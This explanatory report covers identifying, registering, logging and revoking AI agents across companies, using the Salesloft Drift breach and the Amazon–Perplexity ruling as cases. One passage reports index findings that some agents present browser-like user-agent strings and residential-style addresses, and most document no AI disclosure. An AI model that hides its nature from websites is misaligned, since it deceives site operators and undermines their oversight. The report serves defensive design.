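### Which of the OpenID Foundation's gaps have closed?

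South recommended existing standards (OAuth, single sign-on and SCIM) for agents that work in one trust domain while their user is present. Some of the gaps the paper found outside that case have narrowed since October 2025.

| Gap in October 2025 | Progress by December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access across organisations | The IETF approved chaining, and its OAuth group is working on ID-JAG | Wide product support and shared terms for limits |
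| Too many consent requests | MCP's extension lets administrators approve servers centrally | Support from all the products involved, and a way to handle requests about single actions |
| Narrowing permissions along a chain of agents | Several drafts propose ways to record or verify the chain | An agreed standard |
| Approval while the user is away | A new draft ties approval to one exact transaction | A finished standard |
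| One agent serving people with different permissions | Okta sells a product that it says can limit the agent to permissions all of them share | A common protocol |

South already described a partial solution for absent users. An existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets an agent send an approval request to a user's phone and continue other work while it waits. The new draft would add a signed description from the service that will carry out the action.

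Access across organisations has improved most. A company can now pass a user's identity to a partner by an approved method if both companies' software supports it. The company has much less assurance about what happens when the partner passes the task on.

None of this helps when agents work through a web browser, which is another gap South found. If the shipping agent uses the dispatcher's login to fill in the order form on supplier D's website, supplier D receives no grant it could check.

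## Recognising agents that come from outside

An agent contacts the fictional manufacturer's sales address. It introduces itself as the buying agent of a supermarket chain, asks for the trade price list and wants to order 40 pallets of soup on credit. The manufacturer has no contract or shared identity provider with the chain, and the agent is not in its inventory. The manufacturer needs answers to four separate questions before it replies.

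| Question | What the agent might offer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | A name in its web request | Software can send any name, including a browser's |
| Who answers for it? | Proof that it controls a web domain, or a credential naming a company | The domain may belong to someone with a similar name |
| What can it do? | A description of its skills | Its own operator wrote the description |
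| Has anyone checked? | A signed statement from a third party | The check may have covered only the agent's identity |

People easily mistake evidence of who runs an agent for evidence that it can do its job. A certificate for the chain's domain would be good evidence of who runs the agent, but it would not show that the agent can order correctly.

NIST has not yet taken on this problem. Its proposed project on agent identity leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues wrote that later phases might cover public-facing agents or those of private individuals. The scope apparently had not changed by November, when NCCoE's project page still did not mention external agents.

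Companies have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent, and may mistake it for a person, especially if the consumer has given it a password. NIST acknowledged this difficulty in August. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, had told NIST that online commerce needs reliable ways to distinguish humans, authorised agents and malicious bots, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

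### Do agents identify themselves to websites?

Software normally sends a website a user-agent string, a short text that names the program, but an agent can send the string of an ordinary browser instead. A website can also check whether a request comes from one of the agent's internet addresses, but only if the agent's developer has published them.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined how 30 prominent agents handle this. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that were general-purpose, publicly available, fairly autonomous and either popular or made by a major developer. Seven specialists then filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its developer, its tools and its safety tests, and a second person reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents and on corrections from the companies, and did not test the agents' behaviour.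 Only 23% of the companies replied, and just four made substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and its internet addresses | 7 |
| Uses a string like Chrome's and addresses like those of home or local users | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
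| No clear public statement on how it treats websites' access rules | 16 |
| No public results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information on testing by third parties | 23 |

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Six of the developers state that their crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, follow it. Agents that carry out a user's task often ignore it, and the developer of one agent, Browser Use, advertises browsing "like a human".

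The first row does not prove that 21 agents hide what they are, because some may identify themselves in ways that are not documented. The sample also leaves out small developers and single-purpose agents. The AI Agent Index describes the products as of 31 December 2025, and some have probably changed since. The index is still good evidence that a website could not rely on agents to identify themselves.

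### Signed web requests

A signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. The method uses an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures.

1. The company that runs the agent creates a key pair and publishes the public key on its own website.

2. Before the agent sends a request, its software signs selected parts of it. These should include the address of the receiving website and the time, so that nobody can reuse the signature elsewhere or much later.

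3. The receiving website looks up the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who has the company's private key.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index that signed its requests, so a website could learn almost nothing from a missing signature about whether its visitor was a person.

If the supermarket's buyer used ChatGPT Agent, a valid signature would let the manufacturer confirm that the request came through OpenAI's product, but not that the user worked for the supermarket. The supermarket would have to supply that evidence separately.

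### How a registry works

Someone who wants to find an unknown agent, or check one that has just arrived, could look it up in a registry. A registry is a directory that outsiders can search, unlike a company's inventory of its own agents. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one modelled on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Most of the team work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, and one works at Alibaba Cloud.

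The design has three layers. A root keeps the list of approved registries, each registry enrols agents, and resolvers answer searches. Suppose a haulage company called Northline, which owns the domain northline.example, wants customers' agents to find its booking agent.

1. Northline's agent generates a key pair. It sends a registry its public key, its version, its network address and a description of what it can do.

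2. The registry checks that Northline controls the domain. It gives Northline a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records, then looks for the value there. Only someone who can edit those records could have put it there.

3. The registry converts the description to a standard format and creates a name by adding its own ending to Northline's domain, such as northline.example.atiagent.cn. The ending shows which registry enrolled the agent.

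4. The registry issues certificates that connect the name to the public key and version. It records the registration in a transparency log, which is designed to expose later tampering, and publishes the agent's description.

5. Resolvers copy the entries of every registry on the root's list. When the manufacturer's agent searches for refrigerated transport, a resolver removes expired, revoked and untrusted entries and returns the rest.

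6. The manufacturer's agent checks Northline's certificates. For greater assurance it can also check the log, and then whether the DNS records match the certificate's key. It opens an encrypted connection in which both agents prove that they have their private keys.

7. Northline can ask the registry to remove the entry, or let it expire. If a registry itself is compromised or malicious, the root tells resolvers to stop trusting it.

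Zhang and colleagues tried out registration and search on Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen agent platform. In a separate benchmark of their prototype, registration took 58 milliseconds on average, and 99% of registrations finished within 153 milliseconds. Searches took 25 milliseconds on average, and 99% finished within 165 milliseconds. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches per second.

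These figures suggest that computing power would not be the main obstacle to a large registry. At 19,000 registrations per second, the prototype could enrol about 1.6 billion agents in a day. But no person could review agents at that speed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe results or misuse its tools.

Removal is the least developed part of the design. It gives a cheated customer no way to have an agent removed, and Zhang and colleagues leave fuller rules for managing agents' lifecycles to future work. If the root withdraws trust from a registry, the registry's honest agents disappear from searches too. The benchmark did not measure how long a removed agent stays visible before resolvers update their copies.

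### Look-alike names

Proof of domain control does not stop someone from registering a misleading name. A fraudster could buy northline-cargo.example and pass the check, because they control that domain. A customer's agent that searches for "Northline" might then find two properly registered haulage companies and choose the one with the more attractive description.

The names in this design create a second opportunity for deception. Control over a DNS name runs from right to left, so whoever owns atiagent-cn.example can create the name northline.example.atiagent-cn.example without asking Northline or any registry. A hurried reader sees the familiar northline.example first. The design's resolvers would ignore this name because its ending is not on the root's list, but an agent that received it by email might not check.

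The prototype reviews names at registration. The review takes four milliseconds on average, so it must be automatic, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain what it checks for. To protect themselves, companies can use ordinary code, not the model, to compare the whole name with the one they expect. For an important supplier, the expected name should come from a contract or a known contact instead of a search. After the first verified transaction, the manufacturer can store the agent's public key and investigate if a different key appears under the same name.

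### Why a self-written description proves nothing about ability

The card that an agent publishes under the A2A protocol lists its skills, but the agent's operator writes the card. Northline's card could list booking refrigerated lorries across Europe as a skill even if the agent had never booked one. A signature on the card would show who wrote it and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the agent has the skills listed.

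*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such claims with signed credentials. The distributor of a skill, or the provider of a tool, would issue a credential for one particular agent. Another agent would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to the agent presenting it, whether it is current, and whether the skill is within that agent's permissions. A separate identity card would identify the agent's developer, code, operator and setting, each with its own signature, so an attacker who took over the operator's systems could not pass the agent off as another developer's work.

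Under this scheme, Northline could not claim a tool it had never received. But a credential shows only that the agent has the tool. The agent may still use it badly, or the tool may be faulty. Zou and colleagues cite a finding by the technology company Cisco that 26% of the agent skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. InterSAGE is a proposal without measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work in practice.

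To learn whether an agent can do a job, someone has to test it on that job. The manufacturer could send Northline's agent ten sample bookings and compare its results with the correct ones. A third party could run such tests for many customers and sign the results, but it would have to name the version it tested.

### Who admits an agent, and who can remove it

OpenAgenet is a Chinese open-source project that registers agents, tools and skills. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a process in which organisations called registrars review an applicant's evidence and confirm that it controls its keys. A root service then accepts or rejects the application, and authorised search services list the accepted agents. A committee decides which organisations may act as registrars or search services, and can suspend or revoke their authorisation by a vote that reaches a set threshold.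 It records these decisions on a blockchain.

| | Zhang and colleagues' design | OpenAgenet | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits an agent | A registry that the root has approved | A registrar reviews it, and the root service decides | Issuers vouch for separate skills and tools, and each requester checks their credentials |
| Who can remove it | Its owner, or the root by removing the whole registry | Search services drop revoked agents, and the committee can remove registrars and search services | An issuer could let a credential lapse, which would withdraw one skill |
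| Whom the user has to trust | The root and the registry | The root service and the committee | Every issuer whose credentials the user accepts |

With OpenAgenet, a company like the manufacturer gets a simple answer, because the root service has either accepted an agent or not. OpenAgenet also limits each registrar and search service to approved fields, so one approved for industrial agents cannot automatically list medical ones. However, the manufacturer would depend on the people who run the system, and Xu warns that a captured committee or a stolen root key could produce evidence that looks valid. InterSAGE spreads this risk, but the manufacturer would have to decide which of perhaps hundreds of issuers to trust.

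Xu measured how long new entries take to reach the search services. With everything on one computer, about 5,000 entries took 21 to 24 seconds. In an earlier test with different software settings, 2,000 entries took about eight minutes to spread across three computers. Neither test covered removals, which also have to reach every search service before a revoked agent disappears from results.

The project is not yet ready to connect independent networks. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a technical report from November, lists coordination between several roots and broad interoperability between organisations as unfinished work.

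### Linking an agent to a legal entity

A domain name may be enough to find an agent, but it does not identify the company from which the manufacturer could collect a debt. An OpenAgenet registration does not prove which company is behind the agent either, unless the registrar's rules require that check.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system that could help with recognising outside agents. The system gives a company a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, which banks and financial regulators already use. More than two million organisations have one. GLEIF also offers a digital form, the vLEI, which is a verifiable credential. An issuer approved by GLEIF checks the company and gives it a credential, and the company can issue further credentials to people who act for it.

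A supermarket chain could extend this arrangement by signing a statement that a certain public key belongs to its buying agent and that the agent may order up to €20,000 of goods. The manufacturer could then follow the signatures from the agent to the chain and from the chain to GLEIF. Both companies would need software that can process the statement. The number of companies with the older code is a poor guide to how many could use the digital form.

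The credential would show that the company exists and authorised the agent, but not that the company pays its bills. A fraudster can also register a real company.

### Deciding what an unknown agent may do

The manufacturer does not need the same evidence for every request. It could set rules like these for agents that arrive unannounced.

| Request | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Read public product pages | None, but with a limit on requests per minute |
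| See the trade price list | A signature connected to the domain of a real retailer |
| Place a first order | An ordinary company check and payment in advance |
| Order on credit | An approved customer account, and confirmation through a contact the manufacturer found for itself |
| Change a delivery address or bank details | None is sufficient, so a person has to handle it |

The buying agent in the example could therefore get a price list that evening if it proved its connection to the chain, but the 40 pallets would have to wait. These rules also work if a person pretends to be an agent or an agent pretends to be a person, because they depend on the action and not on a guess about who is asking.

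### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Alan Chan and colleagues set out the main case for identification in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the system available to those who deal with it. A user could check whether the system has a safety certificate. After an accident, an investigator would know whom to question, and someone facing a malfunctioning system would know whom to ask to shut it down. They think IDs are most justified where AI systems could have large effects, such as when the systems make payments or contact people.

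They propose relying largely on incentives and do not call for a law requiring every agent to carry an ID. Staufer and colleagues go a little further, concluding that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

Privacy is one reason for caution about agent IDs. If a person's agent used the same ID at a pharmacy, a bank and a political website, the three could combine their records. A separate ID for each session would make this harder. Another option is to identify only the company that operates the agent, but this would not protect someone who runs an agent on a home computer, because no company operates it for them.

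Identification can also harm competition. A shop that can recognise a rival's shopping agent can block it, even if the customer wants to use it. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves but limit the reasons large platforms may refuse them. But websites have legitimate reasons to identify agents. Amazon argues that traffic from AI agents forces it to filter out false advertising views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

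Dishonest operators would ignore any requirement to give their agents IDs, so the burden would fall on honest ones. Supporters can reply that IDs can be useful without catching every bad agent. If banks and shops let only identified agents make payments, an agent without an ID could do less damage. This works less well for ordinary browsing, because a website that restricts every visitor without an agent ID will also restrict people.

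The strongest case is therefore for requiring IDs only for agents that spend money, make contracts or contact strangers. These IDs would identify the responsible operator rather than the user. Requiring IDs for reading public web pages would bring most of the privacy and competition problems with much less benefit.

### Amazon and Perplexity in court

A US lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested whether a website can use computer-crime law to keep out an agent that does not identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

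Staufer and colleagues report Perplexity's general position that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches things for a user. On that view, a website has no more right to turn away the software than to turn away a person shopping for a friend.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

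On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how this law applies to AI agents. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

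How the assistant works mattered to the court. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and shops overnight without a user's instruction.

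The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the two laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The court also found that an order against Perplexity would restrict the development of new AI technology.

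The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings. It limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not settle whether agents' developers could be liable on other legal grounds, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*.

The ruling makes the federal computer-access law a weak basis for excluding an assistant that a customer directs, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. A company there that wants to control such agents will have to rely mainly on its own technical checks and on limits that apply to every customer account, whether a person or an agent is using it. The ruling does not decide whether agents must identify themselves, and it does not require Amazon to serve them.

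## Tracing an incident and withdrawing access across vendors

In August 2025 an attacker used a chat agent's tokens to copy customer data from many companies. The agent, Drift, belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens, which Salesloft stored. Anyone with the tokens could query a customer's Salesforce system as if they were Drift, so the attacker did not need to manipulate Drift's model.

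### The Salesloft Drift breach

The intrusion began five months before the thefts. According to the security notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, then downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the Amazon systems. According to a later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the attacker used Salesloft's own GitHub access tokens. The summary does not explain how the attacker obtained them.

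The timeline below combines Salesloft's notices, the investigators' account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and accounts from two affected companies, Cloudflare (2025) and Rubrik (*Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Supply Chain Incident Response*, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Earliest suspicious activity at Salesloft |
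| 8 August | The attacker starts taking data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The attacker reads a few Google Workspace mailboxes with tokens from Drift's email connection |
| 12 August | The attacker enters Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
| 17 August | The attacker copies Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
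| 22 August | Salesforce notifies Rubrik |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens and warns all Drift customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online, with some connections still disabled |

According to Cloudflare, the attacker spent several days listing the kinds of record in its Salesforce system, counting them and checking how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the attacker started a bulk export at 11:11:56 and had the text of Cloudflare's support cases by 11:15:18. Twenty-four seconds later the attacker deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

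The attacker mainly wanted passwords and keys that would give access to other systems. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare and Rubrik began responding when their vendors notified them. Salesforce told Rubrik that it had detected unusual activity in the Drift application, while Salesloft mentioned only "a security issue" in its first notice. Salesloft also wrongly said at first that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but investigated because it used Drift. Its Salesforce system was unaffected, but it found one exposed email account.

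The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, told its members that the breach "impacted more than 700 organizations". Google's wording is safer because a company could use Drift without losing Salesforce data, as Elastic did.

Revoking the tokens did not cut off all access, because some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys and had to revoke those keys in each product. Salesforce disabled the Drift connection, as its *Security Advisories* confirms, and then disabled all other Salesloft connections as a precaution. Customers who used only Salesloft's main product therefore also lost its connection to Salesforce, although Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in that product.

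### What a log has to contain

An investigator who starts with one bad action needs to find out what caused it, what else the same credential did and what to switch off. Each record therefore needs at least seven fields:

| Field | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| Task identifier, the same in every vendor's log | Find the other records of the same task |
| User | See whose authority the agent used, and ask that person what they wanted |
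| Agent | Stop the right copy |
| Token identifier | Revoke the right credential and find everything else it did |
| Action, including amounts and recipients | Find the step at which something changed |
| Result | Know whether the action happened and how much data came back |
| Time, to the second and in one time zone | Put the records in order |

The token field should contain an identifier rather than the token itself, because anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), draft guidance from NIST and CISA, requires every token to include a unique identifier.

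The Drift breach suggests recording the sender's internet address as well. The attacker used Drift's own tokens, so the user, agent and token fields would have been the same in the attacker's requests as in genuine ones. Salesloft published the addresses Drift used and told customers to treat successful connections from any other address as suspicious. A company that had allowed Drift's tokens only from those addresses would probably have blocked the thefts.

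### Four records of one faulty order

Suppose a salesperson at the fictional manufacturer asks the office assistant to send a supermarket 12 replacement pallets of soup. The assistant passes the task to the customer-records agent, which asks the manufacturer's shipping agent on cloud C to arrange delivery. The shipping agent orders transport from supplier D, and four lorries arrive to collect 120 pallets instead of 12.

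Without a shared identifier, the four logs might contain these records:

| Log | Time shown | Reference | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 10:02:11 | conv-7731 | Passed request to another agent |
| Vendor B | 09:02:14 | SR-20418 | Service request completed |
| Cloud C | 09:02:19 | run-c91e | Transport order sent, 120 pallets |
| Supplier D | 10:02 | 88213 | Order accepted, 120 pallets |

Two of the logs use local time, which is an hour ahead of the time in the other two. Supplier D doesn't record seconds. If several salespeople arranged deliveries that minute, staff could only guess which request led to order 88213. They also couldn't tell whether the salesperson typed the wrong number or an agent changed it.

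Now suppose that every platform records the same task identifier and the fields above:

| Log | Time (UTC) | Task | User | Agent | Token | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 09:02:11 | 5f2c | Salesperson 214 | Office assistant | A-17 | Request replacement of 12 pallets | Accepted by vendor B |
| Vendor B | 09:02:14 | 5f2c | Salesperson 214 | Customer-records agent | B-62 | Request delivery of 120 pallets | Accepted by cloud C |
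| Cloud C | 09:02:19 | 5f2c | Salesperson 214 | Shipping agent | C-08 | Order transport for 120 pallets | Order 88213 |
| Supplier D | 09:02:20 | 5f2c | Manufacturer's account | Supplier D's agent | D-91 | Book lorries for 120 pallets | Four lorries booked |

A search for "5f2c" now finds all four records. The quantity changed in the customer-records agent, so the manufacturer should restrict that agent first and check its other recent requests. Staff needed the quantities as well as the identifier to find the error.

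The platform that receives the user's request should create the identifier, and ordinary software should attach it to each later request, because a model could leave it out or change it. An attacker can attach a genuine identifier to a false request, so a matching identifier helps staff find records that may be related but doesn't prove that they are. If supplier D's software has no field for the identifier, the manufacturer can put it in the order reference.

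### Protecting logs from changes

The attacker in the Drift breach could delete the export job but not the logs, according to Larsen and colleagues. A company should likewise give no agent's account permission to edit or delete logs, and should promptly copy the logs to a system with different administrators.

A hash chain can reveal later changes. For each new entry *e*ₙ, the logging software computes a hash from that entry and the previous hash:

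*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company needs to keep the latest hash somewhere else. For example, the manufacturer and supplier D could exchange their latest hashes every night. The chain still would not show that an entry was false when it was written or that a platform failed to write one.

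### How long to keep them, and the cost to privacy

Suspicious activity at Salesloft began 151 days before the company revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. A company in Salesloft's position that kept logs for only 90 days would have had no record of the first two months. Drift's customers needed less history, because the thefts from their systems began on 8 August. But a company rarely knows which position it will be in. A year is a reasonable starting point for keeping the basic log fields, which take up little space.

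Keeping the full text of prompts and replies for that long is harder to justify. The text may contain customers' complaints, employees' private remarks and pasted passwords, so a thief who copied the log could get the same kind of material Cloudflare lost. The manufacturer might delete full text after 30 days unless investigators need it.

Even the basic fields reveal a lot about employees. The records of salesperson 214 would show when that person starts work, how quickly they handle requests and how often they correct an agent. The manufacturer can replace names with codes, as it does in the grants it sends to supplier D, and let only investigators see which code belongs to whom. If managers could use the log to rate employees, some employees might avoid the approved agents, and the log would miss that work.

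### Why disabling an account may not stop an agent

Disabling an agent's account usually stops it from signing in again, but the agent may still have a valid token, an API key that works without the account, or a task waiting in a queue. It may also have passed work to other agents that have their own credentials. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and that a stored result can remain available after access to its source has ended.

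Whether a token stops working immediately depends on how services check it. In a stateful system, the service checks each session with a central server, so an administrator can end one immediately. In a stateless system, the service checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it doesn't detect that someone has disabled the account. NIST considers stateful systems generally more secure but usually unsuitable across organisations. It acknowledges that stateless systems cannot always revoke tokens immediately everywhere.

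Suppose a token is valid for 60 minutes from 12:00, and an administrator disables the account at 12:05. A service that checks the token offline will accept it until 13:00, so the agent keeps its access for another 55 minutes.

### Three companies, three hours

The delay can grow when authority passes between companies. Suppose the manufacturer's shipping agent gets a 60-minute token from supplier D at 12:00. At 12:59 supplier D's agent uses that authority to get a new 60-minute token from a carrier, and at 13:58 the carrier's agent gets another from a warehouse. The manufacturer disables its shipping agent at 12:05, but none of the other companies checks with the manufacturer.

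| Token issued by | Issued | Expires with no cap | Expires with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier D | 12:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| Carrier | 12:59 | 13:59 | 13:00 |
| Warehouse | 13:58 | 14:58 | Never issued |

Without a cap, authority that started with the disabled agent remains in use until 14:58, almost three hours after the first token. For *n* hops, a token lifetime *L* and an exchange *d* minutes before each expiry, the total is

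*nL* − (*n* − 1)*d*

If there are three hops, each token lasts 60 minutes and each exchange happens one minute before expiry, this gives 180 − 2 = 178 minutes. A fourth company would add another 59 minutes.

The cap in the last column is a simple rule, that a new token may not expire later than the token it came from:

new expiry = min(time now + *L*, parent's expiry)

The carrier's token now lasts only one minute, and by 13:58 the carrier has no valid authority left to pass to the warehouse. All authority in the chain ends by 13:00, however many companies join it.

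The companies have to agree on how to pass on the expiry time. A grant that carries authority from one company to another may be valid for only a minute, so the next company can't use the grant's expiry as the cap. The grant needs a separate field for the latest time any resulting token may expire. A cap also interrupts legitimate long jobs. If finding a lorry takes two hours, supplier D has to ask the manufacturer for new authority, which gives the manufacturer a chance to refuse.

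### Refresh tokens and the NIST and CISA guidance

An agent has to use its refresh token each time it needs a new access token, which gives the issuer a regular chance to end access. If the manufacturer revokes a refresh token at 12:05, the current access token may work until 13:00, but the agent can't replace it.

A thief who has a refresh token can use it to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The Hacker News reported that the attackers stole both kinds of token from Drift, so one-hour access tokens would not have ended an intrusion that lasted days. Even without refresh tokens, an hour was far longer than the three and a half minutes the attackers needed to copy Cloudflare's support cases. Short lifetimes limit repeated theft, but a company also needs limits on bulk exports, because no administrator could have reacted that quickly.

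NIST and CISA finalised their guidance on these problems in September 2026, nine months after the draft (NIST, 2026). It responds to a presidential executive order and is mainly for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, but any organisation that uses tokens can apply it (gHale, 2026, *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens*). The guidance covers token lifetimes and revocation, logging, and protection against the reuse of stolen tokens (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*).

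The December 2025 draft recommended that access tokens be valid for no more than an hour, and that cloud providers let customers set the length. For software that runs unattended, it advised extra controls on refresh tokens, such as registering the devices that may use them and looking for signs of theft. It also told issuers to reject refresh tokens linked to a suspected compromise until the user had signed in again. An organisation that has to comply should take its figures from the final version.

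The guidance also covers theft of the key that signs tokens, which is worse than theft of the tokens because the attacker can make new ones. Revoking individual tokens then achieves little. The remedy is to withdraw the key, so that services stop accepting anything signed with it. In one attack the guidance describes, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The draft recommended replacing signing keys at least every 30 days where a cloud provider uses the same keys for several customers.

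According to Pogorelec, cloud providers have to protect signing keys, issue tokens securely and offer security settings under the guidance, while customers have to configure those settings and review permissions. In the draft's example of how to divide the work, customers also log what happens in their applications, and both sides handle incidents. Vendor B should therefore offer a way to revoke the customer-records agent's tokens, and the manufacturer has to know how to use it.

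### Security signals between companies

One company can tell another that something has changed, rather than wait for a token to expire. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final specifications for sending such notices automatically. One, the Shared Signals Framework, covers delivery, and another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines messages about changes to sessions. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes "robotic users" as well as people, so the messages can concern agents.

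In the example above, the manufacturer could send supplier D a message at 12:05 that it has ended the shipping agent's session. Supplier D's authorisation server would then refuse further requests for tokens. To stop the existing token working before 13:00, supplier D would also have to tell its ordering service, for instance through a list of revoked tokens that the service checks before each order. Supplier D would have to send its own message to the carrier, because the carrier has no connection with the manufacturer. If one company in the chain doesn't support these messages, the companies after it won't receive them, so limiting how long tokens last is still useful.

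The receiving company decides how to respond. It might cut off access completely or, if it doubts the message, block only new orders. It has to verify the sender, or an attacker could shut down a competitor's deliveries with a false warning. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) proposes common requirements so that different vendors' products can exchange these messages, including notices of ended sessions and changed credentials. The profile was still a draft in February 2026.

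A more forceful proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), would let an outside identity provider or security tool ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server would also require the user to sign in again before it issued new ones. The proposal is an individual draft that was due to expire in August 2026. For an agent that works overnight, the company would have to decide what replaces the sign-in, such as the owner's approval.

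Automatic messages could also have shortened a delay in the Drift breach. Salesloft cut Drift's connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until the 23rd. The stolen tokens had stopped working by then, but passwords and keys in the stolen data still worked. A message on the 20th could have given Cloudflare three more days to find and replace them, if it had reached a person as well as a server.

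### Removing one link and keeping the rest

Disabling a shared agent can do unnecessary damage. The customer-records agent works for the service department, but salespeople also send it tasks through the office assistant. If vendor A reports a problem with the assistant, the manufacturer wants to block tasks sent through the assistant but keep the agent running so that the service department can still answer complaints.

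A design called VERA, which Zhou and Zhang describe, treats delegations as a graph and revokes individual links. A shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent path of authority to it remains valid. In the manufacturer's case, the graph might contain these links:

| Link | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson → office assistant | Valid | The assistant can still draft documents |
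| Office assistant → customer-records agent | Removed | Salespeople can't reach the agent this way |
| Office assistant → meeting-booking sub-agent | Removed | The sub-agent loses all access, because it had no other path |
| Head of customer service → customer-records agent | Valid | The agent keeps working for the service department |

To decide whether an agent stays active, software removes the revoked links and looks for a path from an authorised person to that agent. An agent that stays active should keep only the permissions that the remaining path gives it. If the salespeople's revoked link allowed refunds and the service department's remaining link does not, the agent has to stop giving refunds.

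This method works when the problem lies in one delegation. If an attacker has taken over the customer-records agent itself, a valid path from the head of customer service doesn't make it safe, and the manufacturer has to remove every link to it. Revoking a link doesn't cancel tokens that the agent already received through it, which keep working until they expire or their issuer revokes them. When agents come from several vendors, no vendor has the whole graph, so the manufacturer would have to assemble it from the list of callable agents in its inventory.

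### When a vendor reports a compromise

If vendor B reports that someone may have stolen its agents' tokens, the experience of Drift's customers suggests responding in this order.

1. Look up every connection to vendor B in the inventory, including those that vendor B says are safe. Salesloft first named only Salesforce, and Google confirmed the theft of email tokens eight days later.

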